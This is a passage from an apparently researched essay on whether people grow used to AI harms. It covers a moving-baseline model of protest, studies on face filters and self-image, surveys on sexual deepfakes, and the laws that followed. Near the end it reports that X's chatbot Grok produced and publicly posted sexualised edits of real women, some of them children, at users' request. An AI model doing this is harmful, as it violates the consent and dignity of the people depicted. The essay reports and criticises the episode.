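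Visual search studies usually find the opposite effect, in which people looking for a rare target become more cautious about reporting it and miss it more often. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. Participants' concepts widened when they weren't told whether their answers were right, but the usual caution returned once they were. People who come across a doubtful use of AI seldom learn whether they judged it correctly, so their situation is closer to that of the students who judged the dots.

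The research also suggests that complaints could continue even as harm falls. If developers removed the worst uses of AI, people might become stricter about what remained.

### A model of a moving baseline

A simple model illustrates how a moving baseline could suppress protest. Its numbers were chosen for convenience rather than estimated from data on AI.

Let H be the amount of harm, which rises by r points a year from zero. Let B be the baseline, the amount that people are used to, which also starts at zero. The baseline moves towards the actual level of harm at a speed set by k:

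dB/dt = k(H − B)

People protest when the gap between harm and baseline, H − B, exceeds a threshold T.

As the gap widens, the baseline rises faster. Eventually it rises as fast as the harm does, and from then on the gap stays the same. After t years the gap is

H − B = (r/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

which levels off at r/k. Protest therefore comes only if r/k is greater than T, or equivalently if r is greater than kT. The total harm doesn't appear in this condition. However large the harm becomes, nobody protests if it grows slowly enough.

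With k = 0.5 and T = 5, the critical rate is 2.5 points a year. The table compares four cases.

| How harm arrives | Baseline | Gap | Protest begins | Harm at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | Moving | Never passes 4 | Never | n/a |
| 2 points a year | Fixed at zero | Keeps growing | After 2.5 years | 5 |
| 3 points a year | Moving | Levels off at 6 | After about 3.6 years | About 10.8 |
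| 20 points at once | Moving | Starts at 20, then shrinks | At once | 20 |

Harm that rises gradually to 20 points over ten years provokes no protest. When the same 20 points arrive at once, people protest immediately, but after about 2.8 years the gap between the harm and what they are used to falls below the 5 points needed for protest. Anyone who wants to use the anger to bring about change has to act before then. The revolt against Facebook's News Feed roughly followed this course, though the company's concessions could also explain why it subsided.

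The results depend heavily on k, which sets how quickly people adjust. When harm rises steadily, the baseline eventually trails it by 1/k years, which is two years if k is 0.5. Moore and colleagues estimated that the baseline for weather trails by two to eight years, so 0.5 is at the fast end. Harm that grows by 2 points a year never brings protest if the baseline trails by two years, but if it trails by four, protest comes after about 3.9 years, when harm has reached about 7.8 points.

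The model also leaves out several things that make protest more likely. In the model, people respond only to the current gap, but real people can hold a grievance for years and act once they have had enough. Organised campaigners keep records and compare the present with a fixed point in the past. A sudden scandal can reveal harm that built up unnoticed, and people who study AI risk hope that such "warning shots" will prompt action.

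Pauly's idea implies the opposite. Newcomers start with a gap of zero, so each one who replaces an older person lowers the average gap.

### Is AI changing slowly enough?

In the model, people stay quiet only if harm grows slowly compared with how fast they adjust. Much of what has happened with AI looks too fast for that, such as the jump in spending on AI-generated political ads. Spending is not the same as harm, but if the harm from these ads grew at a similar rate, a baseline that trails by two years could not keep up, and the model would predict protest, at least for a while.

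Slower changes fit the model better, such as a chatbot gradually confirming a user's suspicions or a series of small losses of privacy. In such cases, the gap may never be wide enough on any one day for anyone to object.

People may also adjust to AI faster than they adjust to the weather. Someone has only five chances in five years to get used to unusual weather in the third week of January, but a daily chatbot user has more chances than that in a week. If the baseline depends on the number of encounters rather than on elapsed time, k could be much higher for AI, and changes that seem quick could still pass without protest. Nobody has measured r, k or T for any use of AI, so the model can't predict which harms will escape notice.

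The model suggests that the size of each step matters as well as the average speed. Suppose again that k is 0.5 and T is 5, and that harm grows by an average of 2 points a year. If it arrives as 4 points every two years, the gap passes 5 at the second step and people protest. If it arrives as half a point every three months, the gap never gets much above 4.2, so nobody protests. One argument for releasing AI systems in small steps is that people have time to adapt to each one, but in this model a public that adapts easily to every step also gives developers less warning when the steps are adding up to harm.

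## Have face filters changed what people expect a face to look like?

Face filters have improved in small steps, which could let a change pass without protest. There are three concerns about them: filters may harm users' self-image, they may change what looks normal to everyone who sees the results, and they may have made it acceptable to post an altered face without saying so. Experiments support the first over short periods and the second in the laboratory, but there is almost no direct evidence for the third.

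### From cat ears to Bold Glamour

Snapchat introduced live face filters in 2015, and other large platforms soon followed (Buerling, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*). Some filters added obviously artificial features, such as cat ears. Others hid wrinkles and blemishes by blending the colour and brightness of neighbouring pixels, but left the eyes and mouth sharp. Photo-editing apps such as Facetune also offer what the University of Newcastle called "structural" edits, which imitate nose jobs and facelifts.

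Older live filters typically find landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, and fit a digital mask to them. A hand in front of the face can disrupt the fit and reveal the filter. TikTok released its Bold Glamour filter in early 2023, and OPB's *Does the ‘Bold Glamour’ filter push unrealistic beauty standards?* (2023) covered the launch. Bold Glamour stays in place when a hand crosses the face (Pescott, 2023, *How beauty filters like TikTok’s ‘bold glamour’ affect tweens using social media*). This suggests that it generates a new image of the face for each frame instead of laying a mask over the old one, but TikTok would not discuss the design with reporters. The German internet safety project klicksafe warned that users could hardly tell whether someone had edited a video.

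TikTok's Bold Glamour filter changes faces in subtle and specific ways. *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) describes measurements from a plastic surgery journal showing that these changes often match the aims of common cosmetic procedures. *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) found that the filter reinforces Eurocentric standards of beauty, despite TikTok's claims of inclusivity. If filters change people's idea of a normal face, they probably move it towards one particular kind of face.

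Viewers who can't tell that software has smoothed someone's skin may think real skin looks like that, a mistake they wouldn't make with an obvious filter like cat ears. TikTok told reporters in 2023 that it marks videos made with filters like Bold Glamour, which should help, although a mark doesn't show the face underneath. TikTok also encourages creators to label content that AI has generated or significantly edited, and sometimes adds the labels itself, but Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) found that likely AI-made content still appeared without them.

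### Seeing a better version of oneself

In *Digitally curated beauty* (2024), Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz tested filters that make the user look thinner. Dolan (2025) reported in *Social self-comparison* that people who saw themselves slimmed had a stronger wish to lose weight and more symptoms of body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance) than people who watched someone else or used a neutral filter. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz attributed this to people comparing themselves with their own enhanced image. That comparison may be hard to dismiss, because people can't explain the difference by a model's luck or genes.

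The British Psychological Society noted that participants were overwhelmingly White and that many had not grown up with filters that alter faces. People who have always had such filters might react less because they are used to them, or more because they have fewer unaltered pictures of themselves to go back to.

Filters could also affect self-image through visual adaptation, in which people who look at something altered for a while come to see it as closer to normal. In *Changes in the perceived size of the body* (D'Amour, Alexe and Harris, 2022), 30 people looked for five minutes at life-size pictures of themselves that were 20% too wide or 20% too narrow. They then repeatedly chose which of two pictures looked more like them. Participants overestimated their width after seeing the wide picture and underestimated it after seeing the narrow one.

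If a slimmed picture looks right, an accurate one may look too wide. Brooks, Mond and colleagues (2016) found in *Body Image Distortion and Exposure to Extreme Body Types* that people who were shown thin bodies for only two minutes then saw their own bodies, at their true size, as larger than normal.

A longer experiment did not find the same harm. In *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception*, Bould, Noonan and colleagues (2020) recruited 93 women aged 18 to 30. For a week, the women spent five minutes twice a day on a memory task with pictures of other women, altered to look underweight, overweight or neither, and saw about 1,900 images on average. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ in how they rated their own size or in their satisfaction with it. *Mirror exposure following visual body-size adaptation does not affect own body image* reports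 a similar null result.

These results suggest that seeing oneself altered does more damage than seeing altered strangers, as Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz also found. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that filters harm their users' self-image in the minutes after use, but it doesn't show whether the harm accumulates over years or fades as people get used to their filtered faces.

### What looks normal to viewers

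The women in the week-long experiment did change how they judged other people's bodies. At the end, Bould and colleagues asked them to sort 90 pictures of bodies into underweight, overweight and neither. Women who had seen underweight bodies during the week called about six fewer pictures underweight and about six more overweight than women who had seen bodies that were neither underweight nor overweight. Women who had seen overweight bodies shifted in the opposite direction.

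Buerling and colleagues looked for a similar shift with faces, in four experiments with 48 people each. Participants first saw celebrities' faces with the skin strongly blurred, strongly sharpened or unaltered. They then saw two versions of a celebrity's face, one slightly blurred or sharpened, and had to pick the original. The researchers told them to rely on what they knew of the celebrity, not on the pictures they had just seen.

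In the first experiment, people who had been looking at blurred faces mistook a slightly blurred face for the original 17% of the time, compared with 4% for people who had been looking at sharpened faces. Viewing blurred faces therefore made blurring look more natural, but most people still rejected it. All the groups were much more likely to mistake a slightly sharpened face for the original, perhaps because visible pores and wrinkles look realistic. The effect of viewing altered faces also carried over to celebrities participants had not seen altered, and it appeared even when the altered faces were upside down. Buerling and colleagues concluded that people had adjusted to a general visual quality, and found no substantial evidence that the filters had left a robust trace in memory for faces.

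The strong alterations in this study were obvious, yet perception shifted anyway, which complicates the argument about invisible filters. Viewers' perception may still adjust to a face even if a label stops them from believing it is real.

How long such shifts last depends on what people have been looking at. In *Face Adaptation Effects*, a review of the field, Strobach and Carbon (2013) report that the longest-lasting effects come from famous faces in which researchers changed the distance between the eyes and the mouth. *The Importance of Perceptual Experience in the Esthetic Appreciation of the Body* reports one of the shortest effects, a change in how much people liked the look of round bodies.

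| What people looked at | What shifted | How long the shift lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with blurred or sharpened skin | Which version looks original | Present after 5 minutes, unclear after 3 seconds | Buerling and colleagues |
| Famous faces with altered eye-to-mouth distance | Which version looks original | Up to a week | Strobach and Carbon |
| Their own body, widened | How wide they think they are | At least 18 minutes | D'Amour and colleagues |
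| Their own body, narrowed | How wide they think they are | Clear at 6 minutes, not at 12 or 18 | D'Amour and colleagues |
| Underweight or overweight women, for a week | Which women look under- or overweight | Probably hours: a third of participants had last seen the pictures more than 6 hours before | Bould and colleagues |
| Very round or thin bodies | How much people like round bodies | Faded within about 10 minutes | *The Importance of Perceptual Experience in the Esthetic Appreciation of the Body* |

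The effect of blurring and sharpening was present after five minutes but unclear after three seconds. However, the two results are close, falling just on either side of the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the experiments had different designs.

The shift doesn't need to last a week in someone who opens TikTok several times a day, because the next session can renew it. But the same person also sees unaltered faces at home, at work and on the bus. In the experiment on round bodies, the shift faded while participants rated a balanced mix of thin and round ones, which suggests that ordinary variety can quickly restore the old standard. The therapist Zoë Bisbing similarly told Axios that size diversity is still easy to find on the street, at the beach and online. Laboratory studies show that altered images can shift what looks normal, but not that social media filters have done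 so for the public.

#### The advantage of a filtered face

Filters also change how viewers judge a person's character. In *What is beautiful is still good* (2024), published in a Royal Society journal, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues applied a popular AI beauty filter to photographs of 462 people. Each of 2,748 participants rated ten faces on seven-point scales. Nobody rated the same person both with and without the filter, and the researchers did not tell participants that half the pictures were filtered.

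The filter raised the average attractiveness rating from 3.57 to 5.01 and improved the scores of 96% of the people pictured. Participants also rated the filtered faces as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. The filter raised women's attractiveness ratings more than men's, but participants rated women as less intelligent than men, particularly after filtering.

Gulati and colleagues did not test whether anyone's standards had changed, since each participant saw only ten faces in one sitting. But if the scores of the filtered faces in their data follow a bell curve, the average unfiltered face would score below about 97% of them. People who judge a face partly by how it ranks among others they have seen recently would find it plain in a feed full of filtered faces, even without any lasting change in their idea of beauty.

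The advantage of a filter may shrink as more people use one. Differences in attractiveness accounted for about 33% of the variation in rated intelligence among unfiltered faces, but only about 4% among filtered faces. Gulati and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain level, extra beauty adds little. People might still keep using filters, even if they disliked the practice, because going without one when everyone else uses one could put them at a disadvantage.

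### Is it acceptable to hide a filter?

*Swipe right?* (Appel, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) found that women who rated men's Tinder profiles considered the men more attractive with a beauty filter and were more interested in dating them, but trusted them less. Gulati and colleagues found the opposite effect on trust. Perhaps people on dating apps watch for deception, so the women suspected editing and held it against the men. If so, people who hide their use of a filter still lose trust, at least with viewers who might meet them.

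Laws (2023) took the opposite view in the magazine Dazed, writing in *TikTok’s Bold Glamour filter* that exposure and normalisation had given people "filter blindness". This is the drift hypothesis applied to filters, but Laws offered it as commentary, not as a research finding. OPB reported that many TikTok users objected to Bold Glamour when it appeared, saying that it promoted unrealistic standards of beauty. These users could still notice and criticise a filter eight years after Snapchat introduced filters. But people may object to a striking new filter while no longer noticing the ordinary ones.

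To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people every few years whether it is wrong to post a filtered face without saying so, and record how many such faces they see. The experiments on faces and bodies measured how people looked to others or felt about themselves, rather than their views on undisclosed filtering. Counting filter users would not answer the question either, because a practice can be common without people approving of it.

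Reports of patients asking surgeons to make them look like their filtered selfies are weak evidence too. Clinics profit from the demand they describe, and they only see people already considering a procedure. Greater acceptance of filters would not necessarily be harmful, either. Marghitu and O'Meara's *Seamful Sutures* discusses filters as a way to explore gender, including queer and nonbinary identities.

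### Meta's decision on surgery filters

Complaints about filters reached the people who could act on them. In 2019 Instagram's owner, now called Meta, temporarily banned filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. One executive urged a ban because of the risk of body dysmorphia, Quartz reported in 2026 from a trial in California. The company also consulted outside experts, and the plaintiff's lawyer told the court that all 18 had raised concerns (Education Week, 2026).

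Zuckerberg lifted the ban anyway. He testified in February 2026 that Meta had decided to allow the filters in support of free expression, but that "we shouldn't create them ourselves or recommend them" (CBS News). He called an outright ban "overbearing". In a deposition shown at a separate trial in New Mexico, he said the anecdotes people had given him were not convincing as clear evidence of harm (Fortune, 2026).

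This doesn't fit the chain from exposure to persistent harm very well, because concern had not faded and the company had heard it. Meta relaxed its rule because its chief executive gave more weight to free expression and wanted stronger evidence. He had a point about the evidence, since experts can be worried without having data, and the figure of 18 came from a lawyer arguing the other side. But when harm is gradual, a company may wait a long time for clear proof. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz published their experiment on slimming filters in 2024, five years after the ban.

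The California plaintiff, who joined Instagram at nine, said beauty filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snapchat settled similar claims, according to Fortune (2026). Lawsuits like these can revive a complaint years after a company has rejected it, but by then the plaintiffs have already lived with the harm.

Rules on a single app can also leave gaps. The fashion site nss G-Club said TikTok bars minors from using filters that distort their appearance, but complained that another app from the same parent company still offered derogatory filters.

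## Have people become more tolerant of deepfakes?

It is unclear whether people have become more tolerant of deepfakes, because researchers do not seem to have asked the public the same question about them twice. Survey respondents strongly disapprove of sexual deepfakes made without consent, though they judge watching them less harshly than making them. Governments have become stricter as these images have spread, the opposite of what the drift hypothesis predicts. The rules on AI video in politics and entertainment are less consistent, and there is less evidence of what the public thinks about it.

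A face filter alters the user's own picture, but a sexual deepfake usually shows someone who never agreed to it and who can object. Döring and Le (2026) point out that such deepfakes also harm the pornography performers whose bodies appear under the new faces. Performers are largely absent from the debate, so few people have noticed this harm, let alone got used to it.

### One in four

In April 2025 the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) reported in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* that around 25% either saw nothing wrong with viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent (13%) or felt neutral about it (12%).

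The NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a statement from Britain's police chiefs, reports a survey that included a scenario in which someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells them about it, and then shares it with other people after an argument. Thirteen percent of respondents said this should be both legal and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral.

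Most of these people seem to know that deepfakes do harm. In the same survey, 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, so at least 17% of respondents must have called them harmful while accepting them or feeling neutral. They may have thought the harm was small, since most respondents considered other crimes, such as phone theft, more harmful.

Only 14% knew the law on deepfakes, which was changing at the time. In April 2025 it was already illegal in England and Wales to share a sexual deepfake without consent, but Parliament had not yet passed the ban on making one.

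The police described the survey as nationally representative, and the sample did match the population by gender, age, ethnicity and region. But Crest Advisory told the communications regulator Ofcom that, because of the study's design, the results should not be generalised to the wider population. The "one in four people" figure is therefore less certain than the police statement implied.

A single survey can't show drift. If 25% of people were tolerant of deepfakes in 2025, the figure could have been 10% or 40% in 2020.

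People under 45 were more likely to have come across deepfakes, and younger people were more likely to find it acceptable to make or share sexual ones. These age differences don't establish that attitudes have changed over time. Drift would produce them, but people may also become stricter as they get older, or the generations may always have differed. People who already like such material may also look for it, so tolerance may lead to exposure rather than result from it.

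Teenagers don't entirely fit the pattern either. Quinn's *Teens Now Fear Deepfakes More Than Real Nudes* reports that over half of those questioned by the British charity Internet Matters thought it would be worse to have a fake nude of themselves created and shared than a real one.

### The search for an earlier reading

The best earlier evidence is a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, carried out in May and June 2023 and reported in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). Respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely), and the average was above zero for every act in every country. They also rated their agreement that people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a fake video of them without permission, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. The national averages ranged from 1.4 to 1.8.

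Disapproval was therefore strong in 2023, when only 28% of respondents were familiar with deepfake pornography or knew a little about it. But the UK was not among the ten countries surveyed, so this survey can't provide a baseline for the British figures from 2025.

A later paper, *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US. It again found strong condemnation of deepfakes and low familiarity with them. Respondents objected more to deepfakes of intimate partners than to deepfakes of celebrities, and more to images meant for distribution than to images made for private use.

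This is good evidence that most people still object to deepfakes, but a weak test of whether they have become more tolerant, because many of these respondents hardly knew the technology. Henry and colleagues examined both familiarity with deepfakes and judgments of them, but a survey taken at one time can't show which influences the other.

Some evidence links familiarity to milder views. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* (Denia and Durant, 2026) found that people in American focus groups who were closer to deepfake technology had more positive and more nuanced attitudes towards it. However, Denia and Durant asked about the technology as a whole, which also has harmless uses. Umbach and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who used an open-source deepfake tool worried a great deal about its misuse, so familiarity doesn't necessarily make people relaxed about abuse.

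In the survey *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had made an AI video of them without their knowledge. In another survey, *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) asked 1,403 British adults about deepfakes in general.

| Survey | When | Where | What people were asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | May–June 2023 | Ten countries, not the UK | Should making, sharing or viewing be a crime? | Average answer leaned towards yes for every act |
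| Brigham and colleagues | Published 2024 | US | Is a video of you acceptable? | Strong opposition to making and sharing |
| Sippy and colleagues | Published 2024 | UK | Are you concerned about deepfakes? | About 90% concerned |
| Desroches and colleagues | April 2025 | England and Wales | Are these scenarios legally and morally acceptable? | About 25% accepting or neutral |
| Henry and colleagues | Published 2026 | Australia, UK, US | How acceptable are these scenarios? | Strong condemnation |

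No two of these surveys asked a question about attitudes in the same words, so comparing them can suggest trends that don't exist. In the UK, for example, 90% of people were concerned about the spread of deepfakes in society in 2024, and 60% were worried about becoming a victim of them in 2025. The difference isn't evidence that concern fell, because a person can be concerned about the spread of deepfakes without worrying about becoming a victim.

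The figures for behaviour are also hard to compare. In 2023, 6.2% of respondents said they had viewed sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and 2.9% had viewed ones of ordinary people. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reported that 18% of respondents in a later survey said they had deliberately viewed AI-made sexual images. More people probably watch them now, since the tools have spread. But in 2023 the researchers asked this question only of people who already knew something about deepfake pornography, and the two surveys covered different countries.

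In both surveys, 2.6% of Americans admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such material. The later survey counted photographs as well as videos, so one would expect a higher figure even if nothing else had changed. However, people may have become less willing to admit to something that is now a crime.

### Watching and making

People consistently judge viewers less harshly than makers. In the ten-country survey, viewing deepfakes scored lowest of any act, and sharing deepfakes of ordinary people scored 0.68 points higher than viewing them, a large gap on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents in Brigham and colleagues' study strongly opposed people making and sharing videos of them, but some found it more acceptable for people to search for such videos.

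If tolerance grows, it may therefore grow first among viewers. Viewing takes little effort, other people rarely find out, and a viewer can feel that the harm was already done. In the later survey, 29% of men and 8% of women said they had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. Most said they were curious, and the next most common reasons were sexual gratification and amusement. Men were more likely to report feeling amused or aroused, while women more often reported sympathy for the person shown and disgust at the maker.

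The paper on that survey describes a "seeming normalization" of viewing deepfakes. Its figures show that viewing is fairly common, but people can view deepfakes while thinking it wrong to do so, and many of these viewers may have looked only once, out of curiosity.

#### Friends who approve

Accounts from people who make deepfakes come closer to showing how a norm can weaken. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed 10 people in Australia who had made and shared sexual deepfakes and 15 who had been victims. The makers said they had acted out of curiosity, for revenge, or to impress and amuse their friends. Some victims also described blackmail for money. None of the makers gave this as a motive, but blackmailers may be unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

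One man, whom the researchers call Louis, said his friends admired his skill and asked how he did it. Nobody told him to stop, and he described it as "accepted behavior". Another man printed the images on T-shirts as a joke. Seven of the ten makers had also committed abuse with real intimate images, so for most of them deepfakes were probably an extension of something they already did.

These groups of friends may have standards very different from the general public's. A national survey could find strong disapproval even if the people most likely to make deepfakes heard only praise from their friends. But ten interviews can't show whether such groups are becoming more common, or whether their members were tolerant before they met.

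The later survey found similar motives among a larger number of people. Makers most often wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and sharers most often called it fun or a joke. Still, 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the other person's reputation. In the research that Umbach and colleagues review, people judged deepfakes less harshly when they were meant to entertain, so calling abuse a joke may make it easier for others to excuse.

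Marns and Hollett (2026), in *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes*, found that attitudes that excuse or minimise harm were the most consistent predictor of heterosexual men's willingness to make sexual deepfakes. These attitudes may lead to abuse, but the correlation could also arise because offenders adopt excuses to keep a good opinion of themselves, an older idea in criminology that Flynn and colleagues draw on.

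#### Abuse material and desensitisation

The most serious version of the drift hypothesis concerns AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff argue that this material risks making abuse seem normal and weakening the inhibitions of people who might otherwise not offend. They reject the suggestion that synthetic images could reduce harm by replacing real ones.

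The argument is based mainly on theories of sexual offending and on what is known about earlier kinds of material. It is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. Researchers can't ethically expose people to such images to see what happens, and if they study offenders, they can't easily tell whether the images changed the offenders or existing attitudes led them to seek the images.

The experiments on repeated headlines offer only weak support for desensitisation, since participants read about wrongdoing rather than seeking it out or enjoying it. But the case for banning the material doesn't depend on desensitisation. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also describe how offenders use AI to make images of real children, including known victims of abuse, and to blackmail them.

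### Political advertisements and AI slop

Objections to sexual deepfakes are mainly about consent, and labelling a video as fake does not resolve them. Brigham and colleagues cite a study by Kugler and Pace in which labels reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual deepfakes but not in sexual ones. For political and everyday video, the norm in question is more often that people should disclose when a video they publish was made with AI.

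Many of the AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms broke this norm. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported. Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. These uses are not equally deceptive, so the 70% figure doesn't show how many ads misled voters about anything important.

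The figure also doesn't show that disclosure is becoming less common. That would require a comparable figure from an earlier election, and campaigns spent so little on such ads in 2024 that few advertisers had made a habit of disclosing them. Where state law doesn't require a label, a campaign may also omit it because it expects voters to object to the ad's use of AI. If so, the missing label would suggest that the public still objects.

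Social media users call AI content they dislike "slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced material of poor quality. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI-related sense in June 2025. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025. They found complaints about the content and the algorithms that promote it, along with efforts to resist it. Some users enjoyed slop, or defended good AI content as something different.

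This sample overrepresents critics, because people who like a video seldom call it slop. But it does show that some users still noticed AI content after almost three years of it. A shared word probably makes complaining easier, since users can object to a whole type of video without explaining what is wrong with each one.

Many of the posts complained about visible mistakes, such as a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit", or characters with badly merged bodies. As the software improves, these mistakes will become rarer, and people may complain less without having become more tolerant. Other users objected to what the videos showed, such as cruelty to animals or sexual violence, and better image quality wouldn't resolve those objections.

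Companies can also mistake attention for approval. One AI-made video about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat had 186.5 million views. Facebook says it treats AI content like any other, so its recommendation system counts likes and shares as signs of interest. Li and Banks note that users often find that pressing "Not interested" does little. Other platforms have responded more to the criticism. Pinterest has introduced tools to filter out AI content, and TikTok has expanded automatic labelling.

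Labels have become more common on some platforms, but most of the political ads in the Wesleyan sample had none. Disclosure seems to be becoming an official rule faster than common practice.

#### Whose face is it?

OpenAI's video app Sora raised the issue of consent again. When the company released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, living people could decide whether others could put their likeness in videos, but users could freely depict many historical figures. Li and Banks describe how families of dead public figures, including Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr., fought to protect their relatives' dignity. In mid-October, at the request of King's estate, OpenAI stopped users from generating videos of him. It also let representatives of recently deceased people ask for the same protection.

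In this dispute, people objected quickly and their objections had an effect, at least for those with someone to speak for them. But the company's remedy left it to families to find out about the videos and complain. Sora has since closed, so its record can't show whether users would have come to accept such videos over a longer period.

### Stricter laws

Britain and the United States did more about sexual deepfakes as they became common, though it took years. This suggests that people's growing tolerance did not weaken regulation.

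The first widely known sexual deepfakes appeared on Reddit in late 2017. Flynn and colleagues recount that until 2023, the law on intimate images in England and Wales excluded deepfakes on the grounds that a fake image did less harm. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share them without consent, but making them was still legal.

Campaigners, including victims, pressed for a wider ban, and Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill in September 2024. In January 2025, the government announced its own offence of making sexual deepfakes. Parliament passed it that June as part of the Data (Use and Access) Act, more than seven years after the problem became public, but it did not take effect until February 2026.

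In the United States, a member of Congress proposed a federal ban at the end of 2022, but it did not pass. The case that led to the Take It Down Act began in October 2023, when a student at a Texas high school used AI to make fake nude pictures of a 14-year-old classmate and several of her friends. The girl's family struggled for months to get the pictures removed from Snapchat. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about nineteen months after the incident.

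The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but gave them until May 2026 to set up a system for handling requests.

These laws show that campaigners and politicians still regarded the practice as wrong, but they are weaker evidence of what everyone else thought. A determined group can get a law passed even while the average person becomes slightly more lenient. A law may also fail to stop the abuse. Police estimate that the amount of sexual deepfake material grew by 1,780% between 2019 and 2024, and Umbach and colleagues found that people in countries with specific laws still reported making it. Cheap, simple tools can explain this growth even if public disapproval never weakened.

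Victims' silence is also weak evidence that they accept the abuse. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, says only 4% of the people who report abuse to it also go to the police. In the Crest survey, 51% of the roughly 100 people who said they had been victims of a sexual deepfake had reported it to the police. The two groups are very different and the survey included few victims, so the true rate is uncertain. Desroches and colleagues suggest that victims may hesitate to report because they expect the police not to take them seriously.

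### Grok and three weeks of protest

The clearest recent sign that people still object to deepfakes came from X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to undress women in photographs posted there, usually by putting them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often under the original photograph, where the woman and her followers could see them.

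On 9 January 2026, after protests from victims and politicians, X limited Grok's image-editing feature to paying subscribers. The British government called this inadequate. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The sequence took about three weeks, compared with nineteen months for the Take It Down Act. The episode also prompted the British government to bring its ban on making such images into force.

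Regulators could act faster this time partly because they already had laws to use. The images also appeared suddenly and in public, and they came from one large company that governments could pressure. Flynn and colleagues describe "nudify" apps that did much the same thing before Grok, with the results shared in private chat groups. Those apps drew criticism and some legal action, but the response was slower and less widespread. The protest against Grok shows that people could still be outraged after years of deepfakes, though it took images that were very hard to miss.

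## Are AI companions becoming socially acceptable?

Many people now confide in chatbots, but it is unclear whether the public approves of this more than it used to, because pollsters have rarely asked the same question twice. Approval depends on the user and the purpose. In a set of international surveys, about half of respondents accepted an AI companion for someone lonely, but only about one in six accepted an AI romantic partner.

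An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not a company built it for that. Unlike the people shown in sexual deepfakes, companion users chose to be involved, and they often like their companions. If a companion does harm, its user may therefore not want to complain, despite being the person best placed to do so.

### How many people use one?

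Estimates of the share of American adults who use AI companions range from 4% to 27%, depending on the question. The higher figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It counted adults online who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which included romantic chat and company when lonely but also amusement, the most common. Of these users, 31% considered their AI a friend (about 8% of all US adults online), 53% did not, and 15% said it was more complicated than that.

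YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* asked adults directly and found the same figure, with 8% saying they had experienced a "friendship" with a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked Americans separately about companionship and emotional support, and Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* asked about emotional or romantic connections.

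Young people report more use. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. For younger children, the best source is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17.

| Survey | Population | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
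| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adults online | Any of seven social or emotional uses, including amusement | 27% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | US adults | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection | 6% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Australian adults | Ever had a "friendship" with a chatbot | 8% |
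| Gallup, reported by Gault, November 2026 | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US children aged 9 to 17 who use AI | Discussed feelings or personal problems | 37% |

Even among young people, these relationships are seldom intense. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Still, a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI said it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

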